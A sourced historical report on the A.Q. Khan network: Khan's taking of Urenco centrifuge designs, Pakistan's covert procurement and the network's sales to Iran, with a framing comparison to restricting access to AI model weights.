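# The A.Q. Khan network: how Pakistan's centrifuge technology was sold abroad, and what that implies for AI model weights

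## Centrifuges, the people involved and the meaning of denial

The Khan network was a private group of traders, engineers and firms around Abdul Qadeer Khan (1936–2021), a Pakistani metallurgist. From the 1970s its members bought equipment abroad for Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme, which Khan built on designs he had taken from the Netherlands. From the late 1980s they also sold centrifuge technology, and their known customers were Iran, North Korea and Libya. The technology belonged to Pakistan, and until 2001 Khan headed the state laboratory that used it, Khan Research Laboratories (KRL) at Kahuta. But it reached these customers through private dealers, with middlemen and companies in more than 20 countries. In October 2003 Italian authorities seized five containers of centrifuge parts from the BBC China, a ship bound for Libya. Libya gave up its weapons programme that December,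 and Khan confessed on television in February 2004.

### Why enrichment is the hard part

Natural uranium can't be used in a bomb because only 0.7% of it is uranium-235, the isotope that splits readily. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Most power reactors run on uranium with 3–5% uranium-235, while a weapon takes about 90%, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*. The two isotopes are chemically identical, so an enrichment plant has to separate them by mass, which differs by 1.27%. Albright and Hinderstein (2006), in *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts*, call making the explosive material the most difficult step in building nuclear weapons. A state can also make plutonium in a reactor, but Khan's network sold the technology for enriching uranium.

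The process begins at a conversion plant, which turns uranium into uranium hexafluoride (UF6), a compound that becomes a gas at low temperature. A gas centrifuge is a cylinder that spins this gas very fast inside an airless casing. The heavier molecules move towards the wall, the lighter ones stay nearer the middle, and small pipes draw off the two streams. One machine changes the mixture only slightly, so engineers pipe many together in a cascade, where each stage enriches the output of the one before. Once started, a modern machine runs for more than ten years without maintenance, according to exportcontrols.info's *What is a Gas Centrifuge?*, which draws on material from Urenco, the British, Dutch and German enrichment company.

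Operators measure enrichment effort in separative work units (SWU). The effort depends on how much uranium goes in, how rich the product is and how much uranium-235 stays in the waste. Producing a kilogram of uranium enriched to 5% takes 7.9 SWU if the waste still holds 0.25% uranium-235. Lowering that to 0.20% raises the effort to 8.9 SWU but reduces the natural uranium needed by a kilogram. Most of the effort comes early because the amount of material shrinks as enrichment proceeds. According to the World Nuclear Association, a tonne of natural uranium yields 120–130 kg of reactor fuel or 5.6 kg of weapons-grade material. A plant that makes reactor fuel has already done most of the enrichment work needed for weapons-grade uranium, which is why governments treat even civil plants as sensitive.

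Pakistan's first centrifuge, the P-1, derives from early Dutch designs, and its second, the P-2, is a slightly modified German design. Urenco drew on both the Dutch and German work. In Libya, the same machines were called the L-1 and L-2. Glaser (2008), in *Characteristics of the Gas Centrifuge for Uranium Enrichment*, estimates that a P-1 does 2–3 SWU a year and a P-2 does 5–6, so a buyer needs about half as many P-2s for the same result. European commercial machines do far more, at 40–100 SWU a year, but a weapons plant can be small compared with a civil one. The 10,000 P-2s Libya ordered would have supplied some 50,000–60,000 SWU a year, less than half of what one large power reactor needs for its annual fuel. Albright and Hinderstein estimate that a plant with that many machines could have made enough highly enriched uranium for more than ten weapons a year.

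### What a seller can pass on

A buyer who wants to enrich uranium needs drawings, special materials, finished parts or whole centrifuges, UF6 to feed them, and people who know how to run them. A buyer who wants a bomb also needs weapon documents. The network dealt in all of these, but a customer could end up with only some of them.

Drawings and weapon documents cost almost nothing to copy, and the seller still has them after the sale. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that checks nuclear programmes, found that much of the network's sensitive information existed in electronic form, "enabling easier use and dissemination". *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), the agency's closing account of the Libyan case, describes the files on weapon design as the more disturbing part.

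Customs officers can open the containers in which materials, parts and machines travel, but recognising the contents is harder. Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004) reported that his force had shown photographs of the parts from the BBC China to the country's nuclear licensing board, whose experts could not confirm that they came from a centrifuge; such parts "could easily be fitted into many industrial or home components". Parts also have little value until the set is complete. Libya received P-2 components in large quantities from December 2002 but no rotating parts, so it could not assemble a single new machine from them. Even a complete machine may be unusable. Albright and Hinderstein report that one of the two P-2s that reached Libya in 2000 was unfit to run on UF6.

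UF6 is easy to overlook in this list. Libya held 2,263 tonnes of uranium concentrate from Niger, but the IAEA found no sign that Libya ever had a plant that could turn it into UF6. Instead, Libya bought about two tonnes of the gas through the network, after first asking for about 20.

The last item is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and cannot fully write down. Montgomery notes in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that the plans Khan himself took did not include the designers' reasons for choosing one material over another or for setting a given tolerance. Such knowledge moves with people. The network sold some of it as training and continuing technical help, though a course on operating a machine tool is no substitute for experience with a cascade.

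### Denial

Denial means keeping a dangerous technology from those who do not have it, whereas deterrence accepts that the other side has the weapon and tries to prevent its use. Most work against the spread of nuclear weapons is denial, since it tries "to control access to sensitive technologies", in the words of MIT News' *3 Questions*. Export licences, secrecy rules and searches of ships are all means of denial. Denial can also apply to other technologies, including AI model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

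An outsider can get around denial by stealing the technology, as Khan did in the Netherlands, or by developing it independently. Kemp (2014) argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that the second route is underrated. The basic centrifuge dates from the 1960s, and he argues that even developing countries may now be able to build one on their own. If they can, guarding designs and parts is not enough. He also concludes from the centrifuge's history that today's controls would not have stopped the states that developed it.

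KRL's designs at Kahuta came from a theft, but inside Pakistan it held them with the state's full authority. That made it a legitimate holder in the sense of a party that possesses a controlled technology with permission. The technology then spread without another theft or independent invention, through KRL's own director and through intermediaries (the traders, front companies and contractors who stood between holder and buyer). The failure lay between the Pakistani state and this private network, and how much the government knew remains in dispute.

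MacCalman (2016), in *A.Q. Khan Nuclear Smuggling Network*, takes the case as confirmation that a non-state actor could procure and sell a complete nuclear weapons programme. The term fits Khan somewhat awkwardly, since he headed a state laboratory, and it applies only to the seller, since the known buyers were all states. Khan travelled to Afghanistan between 1997 and 2003, and Albright and Hinderstein report suspicions that he or his associates offered nuclear help to al-Qaeda or other groups, but no investigator has established a transfer. Fitzpatrick, summarising a dossier on nuclear black markets, writes that terrorist groups could possibly buy such technology off the shelf, but this is a worry about the market rather than an account of a traced sale.

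### The people

The Malaysian police described a loose network "without a rigid hierarchy". These are the names that recur.

- Abdul Qadeer Khan studied in Berlin, Delft and Leuven. In 1972 he joined an Amsterdam engineering firm that worked for Urenco's Dutch partner, and in 1976 he founded the laboratory that later bore his name.
- B.S.A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, took over his family's company in 1985 and won contracts to sell air-conditioning equipment to KRL. He became Khan's confidant and later arranged for a Malaysian factory to make centrifuge parts.
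- The Tinner family is Swiss. Friedrich Tinner, a mechanical engineer, allegedly dealt with Khan from the 1980s and found suppliers for parts. His son Urs worked as a consultant in the Malaysian factory from April 2002, and another son, Marco, owned a company through which some of its machines came.
- Peter Griffin, a British businessman with interests in Dubai, allegedly drew up the plan for a workshop in Libya that was to make centrifuge parts.
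- Gotthard Lerch, a German living in Switzerland, had worked for the vacuum-technology company Leybold Heraeus. He allegedly tried to buy pipes in South Africa for the same workshop.
- Gerhard Wisser was a German engineer who set up a company in South Africa, according to The Himalayan Times.

The allegations against Griffin and Lerch in this list come from Tahir, who had reason to play down his own part. The US State Department's *Designation of A.Q. Khan and Associates for Proliferation Activities* (2009) announced sanctions on 13 people and three companies, including Khan, Tahir, Griffin, Lerch and Wisser but none of the Tinners. The legal notice in the Federal Register (2009) records an administrative finding, not a conviction, that these five and others "knowingly aided or abetted" a state without nuclear weapons in acquiring nuclear material outside inspection.

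### How far to trust the evidence

The IAEA's reports are the best evidence on Libya, because inspectors could compare what Libyan officials told them with equipment, dust samples, shipping papers and the accounts of network members. When the IAEA calls a state's account "consistent", it means that the account has no internal contradictions and agrees with everything else the agency knows. The weaker phrase, "not inconsistent", means that the agency lacks the information to confirm the account but has nothing credible against it. The IAEA used the stronger phrase for Libya's statements about the P-2 order, but only the weaker one for its account of the 1980s and early 1990s. Libya's first timeline, from December 2003, had left out every contact with the network before 1995. The agency learned of those contacts from people in the network in early 2007, and Libya then dated the first to January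 1984. Inspectors also traced the route of the UF6 cylinders but never confirmed where the uranium came from.

Khan's dealings with North Korea are less well established. The agency had no active investigation there when Albright and Hinderstein wrote. The State Department stated the sales to Iran and Libya as fact, but wrote only that the United States "believes" Khan supplied North Korea.

The Malaysian police report of 20 February 2004 has the most detail on names, meetings and money, but it is much less reliable. Much of it is Tahir's recollection. He dated Libya's approach to Khan to 1997, thirteen years after the meeting that Libya later admitted to the IAEA. The police themselves wrongly explained UF6 as "enriched uranium", since natural uranium takes the same chemical form, and they counted 14 types of component from the Malaysian factory in one paragraph and 12 in another. They also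 cleared the factory's owner, Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), finding that its managers believed they were making parts for the oil and gas industry. The managers may well have been deceived, given that experts could not identify the parts either, but the finding suited the government that published it. The largest shareholder in SCOPE's parent group was the prime minister's son, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *NONPROLIFERATION* (2005) points out. The police report is more reliable where it copies delivery notes or lists the contents of the seized containers. That list also corrects press accounts of the time, such as the Council on Foreign Relations' statement that the ship carried 1,000 centrifuges, when it carried parts.

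Courts can compel witnesses and test what they say, but only about the people on trial, and MacCalman finds that prosecutors have won very few cases against the network's members. The Swiss file on the Tinners is also incomplete because the Swiss authorities destroyed key evidence. According to the Arms Control Association's *Swiss Destroy Key A.Q. Khan Evidence*, Khan responded that the lost papers would have gone "a long way" towards proving his innocence, which is hard to test without them.

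Much of what the public knows about how the American and British services watched the network comes from memoirs by intelligence officers. These officers are judging their own work, and outsiders cannot see the reports behind their accounts. A speech by George Tenet, then director of the CIA, gives an idea of the tone. He said the network was "now answering to the world for years of nuclear profiteering" on 5 February 2004, the same day that Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, pardoned Khan.

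In his televised confession of 4 February 2004, Khan took the blame and insisted that there had never been "any kind of authorization for these activities by the government". In 2008 he retracted the confession, saying in an interview quoted by Time that it was "not of my own free will". AFP's *Disgraced Pakistan atomic scientist AQ Khan recants* (2008) reports his claim that he had only introduced Libya and Iran to Western businesses. By that July he was also accusing Musharraf, the army and military intelligence of involvement, according to Arms Control Wonk (2010). A retired general who ran Pakistan's nuclear security body responded that the evidence against Khan was irrefutable, according to Dawn's *Dr Khan says he made confession under duress*. Pakistan let the IAEA send Khan written questions but allowed no outsider to interview him.

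Khan had a motive both for confessing and for retracting his confession. Confessing brought him a pardon and protected the government. When he made the retractions, he was under house arrest and wanted to regain his freedom and restore his reputation. Documents, equipment and other members of the network support his confession about the sales to Libya, but nothing comparable supports his claim to have acted alone. His later story about Western businesses fits the deliveries better than the designs. Intermediaries arranged for companies in other countries to make the equipment, but the IAEA concluded that Libya's centrifuge know-how came from a single source.

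## Designs taken from Urenco and a buying network for Pakistan, 1972–1986

### How Khan gained access

Khan found the designs for Pakistan's centrifuges at Urenco, which worked under a three-country agreement, the Treaty of Almelo. The Dutch partner, Ultra Centrifuge Nederland (UCN), ran an enrichment plant in Almelo and gave research work to FDO, a laboratory in Amsterdam. Khan joined FDO in May 1972, the year he finished his doctorate in metallurgy, to help strengthen the centrifuges' metal parts. The security check was very light. According to Time's *How another country is joining the nuclear club*, he claimed on a questionnaire that he would soon become a Dutch citizen.

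Within a week Khan was visiting the plant at Almelo. Laufer (2005), in *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology*, writes that Khan had no official clearance to go there but went many times with his employers' consent. Under the treaty, all three governments had to agree before a citizen of another country could see the centrifuge designs. The joint commission that handled such cases never ruled on Khan because a Dutch security officer did not tell it about him. The officer later had to retire. These details come from a British government file, which *Part 1* (2021) summarises.

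The file contains two accounts of Khan's clearance. In one, he was cleared only for "restricted" papers and came to work on "secret" ones through a misunderstanding. In the other, the Dutch had cleared him to "secret", and their mistake was not involving the other two governments. Either way, he had a valid clearance for part of the work, and nobody seems to have checked its limits. Officials also assumed that any security clearance allowed access to information useful for making nuclear weapons, though the vetting had a different purpose.

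Khan's best opportunity came in late 1974, when UCN asked him to translate documents on two German centrifuges, the G-1 and G-2, into Dutch. He worked on them for 16 days without supervision. He also spent several days in a part of the Almelo site known as the "brain box", and staff saw him in the production area with a writing pad. He could take documents home to translate, and his wife helped.

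Khan had already offered his services to Pakistan by the time of the translation. After India tested a nuclear device on 18 May 1974, he wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, in September. The two men met that December, according to *Could Anything Be Done To Stop Them?* (Perkovich, 2006). Pakistan tasked him with collecting plans for making centrifuges, according to *The Battle of the Khans* (Krepon, 2012). *Part 1* finds no sign in the British file that Khan took the job in 1972 in order to spy. If that is right, even a thorough check when he was hired might have found nothing, and the Dutch would have had to check him again after India's test.

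In mid-1975 Khan asked Frits Veerman, a technical photographer at FDO, to photograph centrifuge drawings at Khan's home. Veerman later reported this to the authorities, and *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (2021), a review by the Dutch interior ministry, includes his account. In October 1975 Khan asked suspicious questions at a nuclear trade fair in Switzerland, and FDO moved him off centrifuge work. He left for Pakistan on 15 December. Laufer writes that he took copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 companies that supplied centrifuge parts and materials.

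In January 2006 the Dutch economics minister, Laurens Jan Brinkhorst, told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that Khan had probably taken no blueprints, only contacts and knowledge of suppliers. Farah Karimi, an opposition member, objected that the IAEA had reported finding blueprints in Iran that were supposed to match those from the Netherlands. Brinkhorst's version is hard to believe, since Pakistan had working prototypes by 1978 and could hardly have built them from knowledge of suppliers alone. But Khan's collection had gaps. In 1977 he wrote to Veerman from Pakistan, asking for photographs of things that Dutch law treated as state secrets.

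### Which machines became the P-1

Khan had seen several designs, and writers disagree about which became the P-1. Laufer traces it to the German G-1. *Project Butter Factory* (Slijper 2007) traces it largely to two Dutch machines, the CNOR and SNOR, perhaps with elements of a newer Dutch model, the 4-M. More evidence supports the Dutch origin. Stop Wapenhandel, the anti-arms-trade group Slijper worked for, cites experts in the trade journal *Nuclear Fuel* who found that parts of the P-1 resemble the 4-M. A secret 1979 Dutch report also recorded that Khan had access to 4-M technology, and he had done metallurgical research on piping for it.

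The Dutch government left the 4-M out of its 1980 report, as the Dutch website Kernenergie in Nederland points out. That may be one reason some later accounts trace the P-1 to German machines instead. There is no such dispute about the P-2, which came from the G-2.

### A laboratory outside the Atomic Energy Commission

Pakistan already had a bomb programme when A.Q. Khan came home. Bhutto had started it in January 1972, a month after Pakistan lost a war with India and its eastern half. The Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission ran the programme under Munir Ahmad Khan, who was not related to A.Q. Khan. The commission planned to make the bomb from plutonium and was negotiating with France for a plant to separate it. At the meeting in December 1974, A.Q. Khan attacked both the plutonium plan and Munir Khan's leadership. Bhutto had reason to listen, because the supplier countries were tightening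 their rules after India's test and the talks with France were moving slowly.

Khan joined the commission in 1976 and soon clashed with it. Krepon writes that he found it difficult to work under Munir Khan "or anybody else". In July Bhutto gave A.Q. Khan autonomous control of uranium enrichment, and on the 31st Khan founded the Engineering Research Laboratory, which General Zia ul-Haq renamed after him in 1981. Zia, who had overthrown Bhutto in 1977, played the two Khans against each other, siding first with A.Q. Khan and later with Munir Khan.

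Khan's letters give some idea of what this autonomy meant. In 1978 and 1979 he wrote to Aziz Abdul Khan, a Canadian-Pakistani engineer he was trying to recruit, and Canadian police took the letters after arresting the engineer in Montreal in 1980. In the long excerpts quoted in The Nation's *Pakistan’s Bomb*, Khan describes a colonel's buying trips to Japan, Germany, England and Switzerland, a colleague's training in the United States, and his own plans to travel to Germany and Switzerland for materials. American documents from the same two years, in the National Security Archive's *New Documents Cite A. Q. Khan’s Lead Role in Pakistani “Shopping Expeditions”*, also describe him as in charge of the buying.

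Khan's control over money is less well documented. Dutch television once showed a payment list of his that included the electronics company Philips, as Brinkhorst confirmed to the Tweede Kamer. The list suggests that he kept track of individual suppliers, but it does not show who set his budget or whether anyone checked it.

The laboratory worked fast. Laufer dates its first enrichment of uranium to 4 April 1978, though Khan wrote in a letter that June that his team had first "got the right product" on 4 June.

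### Buying a plant in pieces

Pakistan could not order a complete centrifuge plant, so its buyers ordered the parts. They started before Khan left the Netherlands. In August 1975 S.A. Butt, a physicist at the Pakistani embassy in Belgium, asked a Dutch company for high-frequency inverters, which control centrifuge motors. Other scientists and army officers worked as "diplomats" at Pakistani missions around the world and bought from hundreds of companies in at least 20 countries, according to The Nation.

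The largest known Dutch order shows why parts were so useful. Between November 1976 and September 1979, Van Doorne's Transmissie, a company in Tilburg, sent Pakistan 6,200 tubes of a special hard steel. In February 1979, two UCN employees came across tubes from the Netherlands by chance at a French firm that did further work on them and also worked for UCN. The supplier's name became public only when a law student published it in his university's newspaper, according to an American cable released by the National Security Archive.

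Slijper reports that the Dutch economics ministry knew of the order from the start and that the company's managers were convinced the tubes were for centrifuges. A court still acquitted the company in 1984. The judges found no proof that anyone had developed the tubes specifically for centrifuges, and under the export law of the time it did not matter that Pakistan might use them that way.

Henk Slebos, a Dutch metallurgist who had studied with Khan in Delft, became one of his main suppliers. Until 1976 he worked for a UCN subcontractor, which dismissed him after UCN complained about his curiosity. Khan asked him for goods early in 1977, and Slebos went on to deliver "the whole range from electronics to the construction materials". He hid the contents of shipments and used front companies to hide their destination. In 1981 Philips sold equipment worth 800,000 guilders to Opak Intertrade,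 a Swiss letterbox company that Slebos had set up. Opak resold it to PAK Chemical in Islamabad, a cover for Khan's project. Philips later said that it had supplied spare parts for cooling machines and had thought the chemical firm was the user. Philips may well have believed this, since the industry sold hundreds of such machines every year.

Slebos also split up orders. In 1983 he sent an American oscilloscope towards Pakistan through Sharjah, a route that a general in the Pakistani government's procurement office had suggested, and sent four boxes of related parts directly to Rawalpindi with another shipping firm. Customs officers stopped the oscilloscope at Schiphol airport. Two years later he applied for a permit to export 10,000 steel balls of a size that UCN used in its centrifuges, and described them as bicycle parts.

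In much of this trade, the seller did not need to deceive anyone. The Arms Control Association's *Turning a Blind Eye Again?* quotes Khan saying of foreign businessmen in 2001, "They literally begged us to buy their equipment." Companies also sent people. A German team spent five days at the laboratory in 1978, and Khan expected Japanese specialists to supervise work there. Aziz Khan declined to move to Pakistan but agreed to spend his holidays training its young engineers. Help from visiting specialists was one way to acquire the tacit knowledge that the stolen drawings lacked.

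Pakistan's government backed the buying network. American records on the 1987 arrest of Arshed Pervez, a Pakistani charged with illegal procurement, describe the network as having Islamabad's "approval, protection, and funding", according to the National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013).

Export controls slowed the work. *Pages 3-4 from FCO 96952* (2023) summarises a report in a British Foreign Office file on how British officials discovered that Pakistan had bought inverters from Emerson Electric, an American company, and wanted more. Emerson's British subsidiary was selling the same type that Britain used in its enrichment project. A member of parliament asked about the sale in the summer of 1978, and the shipments had stopped by the autumn. Khan blamed a German supplier for tipping off the Labour Party after losing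 an order. Telegrams in Wilson Center's *U.S. and British Combined to Delay Pakistani Nuclear Weapons Program in 1978-1981* show that Britain and the United States began a secret diplomatic campaign against purchases of "gray area" goods late that year. In the spring of 1979 Khan wrote, "From everywhere our food is being stopped," using "food" as code for equipment.

But when one country refused an export, the order often moved to another. The Dutch refused Slebos a licence for a Japanese lathe in the mid-1980s, and his lawyers told the court that the Pakistani customer then bought two identical machines directly from Japan. American diplomats protested dozens of times about electrical components that reached Pakistan through Turkey. The Turkish government answered that its laws gave it no power to interfere. Washington did not press the matter in public, because an official finding would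 have obliged it to cut military aid to Turkey, a NATO ally.

### The exchange with China

In September 1976 Khan went to Beijing with the Pakistani delegation to Mao Zedong's funeral and briefed Chinese nuclear officials on the technology he had taken, according to Unredacted's *The China-Pakistan Nuclear Connection Revealed* (2009). The article calls this gaseous diffusion, but Khan's expertise was in centrifuges, a different enrichment method. Pakistanis later helped build an enrichment plant at Hanzhong, and China provided UF6 in return. If this account is right, China benefited from the Urenco designs about a decade before Iran did, through a deal between two states.

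China also reportedly gave Pakistan a weapon design. Laufer writes that the design was for a bomb China tested in 1966 and that Khan acquired the blueprints in the early 1980s, while the Arms Control Association dates the transfer to 1983. The best evidence is a set of documents that surfaced in Libya two decades later. Albright and Hinderstein report in *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* that the set includes dated notes in English from lectures by Chinese weapons experts. The note-takers mocked Munir Khan's rival programme, so they probably worked for A.Q. Khan. His laboratory therefore seems to have had its own copy of the design, even though the commission went on to develop Pakistan's first weapons.

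### Why the Dutch did not stop him

It is unclear when the Dutch began to suspect Khan. Laufer writes that Dutch intelligence began watching him soon after he arrived because he asked about matters outside his own projects, but the British file records no concern before 1975. A former security agent at Almelo has said that he reported Khan's questions to his superiors in The Hague and that they told him to leave the matter alone.

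Veerman's warnings are better documented. The Dutch interior ministry accepts that he made two anonymous calls to FDO's parent company in 1975, though it could not establish whether he named Khan. In September 1976 he described his suspicions to the company's directors, with an officer of the BVD, the internal security service, present. In mid-1977 he showed FDO's management the letter in which Khan asked for photographs. By his account, a director told him it would be better to burn it. That October FDO applied for permission to dismiss him, citing a lack of work, and he lost his job in July 1978. The BVD next spoke to him in July 1979. The whistleblowers' authority has since found it plausible that his reports were connected to his dismissal.

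FDO meanwhile did business with Khan, its former employee. Its sales manager went to Pakistan in 1976, 1977 and 1979 on trips that Khan had organised, and he briefed the BVD before and after each one. It therefore seems more likely that the BVD chose to watch Khan than that it did not know what he was doing. The justice minister, Piet Hein Donner, gave parliament a different explanation in 2006. He said that prosecutors needed firm evidence of a crime and had none until 1979, when it emerged that Pakistan was building an enrichment plant. This may be a fair account of the prosecutors, who never heard from Veerman in the 1970s, but it does not explain the conduct of the BVD, which had heard from him.

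Ruud Lubbers, who was economics minister in 1975 and prime minister in 1986, has said that the Americans asked the Dutch in both years not to act against Khan. He summed up their position as "give us all the information, but don't detain him". Lubbers was well placed to know, but he was speaking some 30 years after the first request. Donner told parliament that he had found no sign of American influence in the files. The criminal file had disappeared by then, but he argued that contacts with a foreign service were very unlikely to have been recorded there. Richard Barlow, who analysed Pakistan's programme for the CIA from the mid-1980s, remembers instead that Washington constantly pressed the Dutch about Khan and Slebos. No published document settles whether Lubbers or Barlow is right, and both could be, since officers who wanted to follow the network and officials who wanted to close it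 may have sent different messages.

The scandal became public in 1979. The Dutch government investigated and sent a report to parliament on 29 February 1980. The British prime minister told the Commons that the Dutch "deeply regret what has occurred", according to Hansard (1980). The Dutch government withheld the fuller, secret version until November 2005, when Ministerie van Economische Zaken's *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2005) released its main text with names blacked out.

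On 14 November 1983 a court in Amsterdam convicted Khan of espionage in his absence and gave him a four-year sentence. An appeal court overturned the verdict in 1985, without ruling on the substance of the case, because prosecutors had sent the summons to an address where he was not living. Donner dated the appeal ruling to 1983, but the 1985 date in Laufer's chronology is more likely because the surviving verdict is from November 1983. Prosecutors decided against a second trial because Pakistan would not extradite Khan and they did not know where to send a new summons. They closed the case in 1986. Krista van Velzen, a member of parliament, pointed out that Khan had since returned to the Netherlands several times, sometimes with official permission.

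Slebos also received a light punishment. He was sentenced to a year in prison in 1985 over the oscilloscope, but an appeal court reduced this the next year to a suspended sentence and a fine of 20,000 guilders. He had told the court that he knew he was risking a fine but continued because he needed the money. The authorities had more success when they warned suppliers privately. In 1982, Slebos was looking for steel parts that officials suspected were for a bomb. Ministers judged that a prosecution was unlikely to succeed, but at least three companies agreed not to deal with him. According to the newspaper NRC Handelsblad, some of the parts still reached Pakistan through a Turkish associate.

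### What Washington wanted more

In the mid-1970s, American officials focused on a plutonium plant that France had agreed to sell Pakistan. They pressed France to cancel the sale and in 1976 offered Pakistan attack aircraft to give up the deal. France pulled out in August 1978. By then Khan had prototype centrifuges running, and Perkovich observes that the French plant had become something of a decoy, though Pakistan had not intended it as one.

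In April 1979, after learning of the plant at Kahuta, the United States cut off economic and military aid. *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* (National Security Archive, 2010) shows that the Carter administration's efforts to roll back the programme failed. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December. Pakistan was the route to the Afghan resistance, and on 26 December the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, wrote to President Carter that "our security policy toward Pakistan cannot be dictated by our nonproliferation policy".

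The Reagan administration gave Pakistan $3.2 billion in economic and military aid, and Congress waived the nuclear sanctions for six years. The administration had good information about the bomb programme at the time. In 1984 the ambassador in Islamabad wrote, in a classified assessment of the CIA's station chief, that he would "sleep better" if the station found out less about it. The Arms Control Association article that quotes Brzezinski's memo and the ambassador's letter is a polemic against American policy, but both documents support its main charge. The Pressler amendment of the mid-1980s made aid depend on a yearly presidential statement that Pakistan had no nuclear device, but even this served to protect the aid. Perkovich writes that the administration encouraged the amendment to head off harsher sanctions.

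Perkovich doubts that any single action could have made Pakistan give up the bomb, because its leaders were so determined to match India. Arresting Khan in Amsterdam in 1975 would not have changed that aim, but it would have kept him, the supplier list and his knowledge of how to use it out of Pakistan. It might have left the country with only a slow plutonium programme.

By the mid-1980s Pakistan had enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon. Around then Khan reportedly began ordering twice as many components as Pakistan needed. Western intelligence services, which believed he was still buying only for his own country, apparently missed the change.

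## Sales to Iran and North Korea, and what Pakistan's government knew, 1987–2001

### How buying turned into selling

By the mid-1980s KRL was moving from the P-1 to the more productive P-2, and Khan had P-1 machines and parts that Pakistan no longer needed. *A.Q. Khan and onward proliferation from Pakistan*, a chapter in the 2007 dossier on nuclear black markets by the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) in London, traces the export business to this surplus. The network also bought new P-1 materials to resell, which would explain the orders that exceeded Pakistan's needs. Some of these goods may never have reached Pakistan, since the network could store them in Dubai and ship them from there. Albright and Hinderstein add that exports brought more business to Khan's foreign suppliers.

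Hardly anyone in Pakistan could stop Khan. He could import and export more freely than any organisation in the country, and only the president had the authority to question what he shipped. For more than two decades nobody checked his foreign travel. KRL's own security staff reported to him, and their job was to protect the laboratory from foreign spies.

The IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, called the network a nuclear "Wal-Mart". Tertrais (2007), in *Not a 'Wal-Mart', but an 'Imports-Exports Enterprise'*, objects that the name leaves out where the network came from. He calls it "a privatized subsidiary" of the larger, state-run network that bought for Pakistan's own programme. His longer study, a chapter in Sokolski's *Pakistan's Nuclear Future* (2008), shows that Lerch, Griffin, Slebos and Friedrich Tinner had all supplied Pakistan before they took part in the exports. The methods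 they had used to get goods past Western export controls and into Pakistan worked equally well for other customers. Tertrais estimates that about 50 people were actively involved, with a dozen or so close to Khan, and that some of these competed with each other.

In 1987 scientists at KRL began publishing papers on more advanced centrifuges, including information about parts and assembly that Western countries kept secret. Albright and Hinderstein think the papers may have served as advertising.

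### The first sale to Iran

Iran first sought enrichment technology from the Pakistani government. According to officials close to President Zia, he told the managers of his nuclear programme to "play around" with the Iranians without giving them anything substantial. In 1987 the two countries' atomic energy commissions signed an agreement on peaceful cooperation under which at least six Iranians would train in Pakistan, but Iran did not get the enrichment technology.

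Iran has told the IAEA that it decided in the mid-1980s to buy centrifuge technology on the black market. The best records of what followed are three reports to the IAEA's board: two titled *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran*, from September and November 2005, and *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council resolutions* (2007). On 28 February 1987 the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation wrote to the prime minister about the plan, asking for it to be "treated fully confidentially". The prime minister endorsed it on 5 March.

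The two sides met in Dubai that year. According to the IISS dossier, the network sent Tahir and his uncle, S. Mohamed Farouq, who ran the family's computer business. Heinz Mebus, a German engineer and old friend of Khan's, reportedly attended some of the meetings. Tahir later told the Malaysian police that he became involved with Khan in 1994 or 1995. If the IISS is right, he left out his first seven years, just as he dated Libya's approach to Khan far too late.

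The network's offer to Iran was a single handwritten page. Iran showed it to inspectors in January 2005 but did not give them a copy until October 2007, and the IAEA had still not identified the author by then. The page lists a dismantled centrifuge with drawings and specifications, plans for a "complete plant", materials for 2,000 machines, and supporting equipment, including a water purification plant and a fully equipped workshop. It also lists equipment for turning UF6 back into uranium metal and casting it, which a weapons programme would need but a reactor fuel programme like Iran's had little use for.

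Iran says that it took only drawings, specifications and some components of two dismantled centrifuges, and that it bought other equipment on the list directly from other suppliers. The network helped with those purchases by including supplier information that the IISS dossier calls a "buyer's guide". Iran says it refused the casting equipment. It did receive a 15-page document on making uranium metal and casting it into hemispheres, a form related to weapon components, but says the network added this without being asked. The IISS finds that claim hard to reconcile with the exchange of price lists, but IAEA inspectors saw no sign that Iran had carried out the process.

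The IAEA judged Iran's account of its 1987 P-1 purchase "consistent" with the other evidence. It was less certain about Iran's account of 1987 to 1993, which it called "not inconsistent" with its findings. Iran says that during those years it had only three researchers on the project and no contact with the network, even though it was having technical problems.

### The second sale, 1993–1999

Iran's account of the second sale kept changing. Iran initially said that its atomic energy officials and the network first met about the sale in October 1994. It then gave the IAEA shipping papers that showed deliveries from January 1994. After checking one official's passport, Iran reported that he had made two trips, in August and December 1993, which the stamps appeared to confirm.

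According to Iran, the network first approached an employee of a company that bought computers for the state planning office. The IAEA could not confirm this, but it is plausible because Tahir's family business in Dubai sold computers and would have had an ordinary reason to talk to such a company.

The network supplied Iran with P-1 drawings and components for 500 machines. Iran had earlier acknowledged two shipments, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Criticizes Iran Cooperation*, but the papers it handed over in 2005 indicated four and did not show what they contained. Tahir remembered forwarding two containers of used centrifuges from Dubai to Iran, at Khan's request, on an Iranian-owned merchant ship. In 2007 the IAEA concluded that Libya had originally ordered most of these goods and that the network delivered them to Iran instead between 1994 and 1996. Tahir's account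 and the IAEA's are compatible if the network had promised Pakistan's old machines to Libya and then sold them to Iran.

Many of the components Iran received were of low quality, and some machines were reportedly damaged when the Iranians unpacked and tried to assemble them. The components also carried traces of highly enriched uranium from their use in Pakistan. Iran told the IAEA in 2003 that it had made its centrifuges itself. It admitted that they came from abroad only when inspectors confronted it with the uranium particles.

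Iran complained, and the network kept in touch. Albright and Hinderstein count 13 meetings between 1994 and 1999. A 2005 IAEA report gives "up to ten" for 1996–1999, which is consistent with their count if about three meetings took place before 1996. Iran says these later meetings dealt with the bad components and with technical questions about running the P-1.

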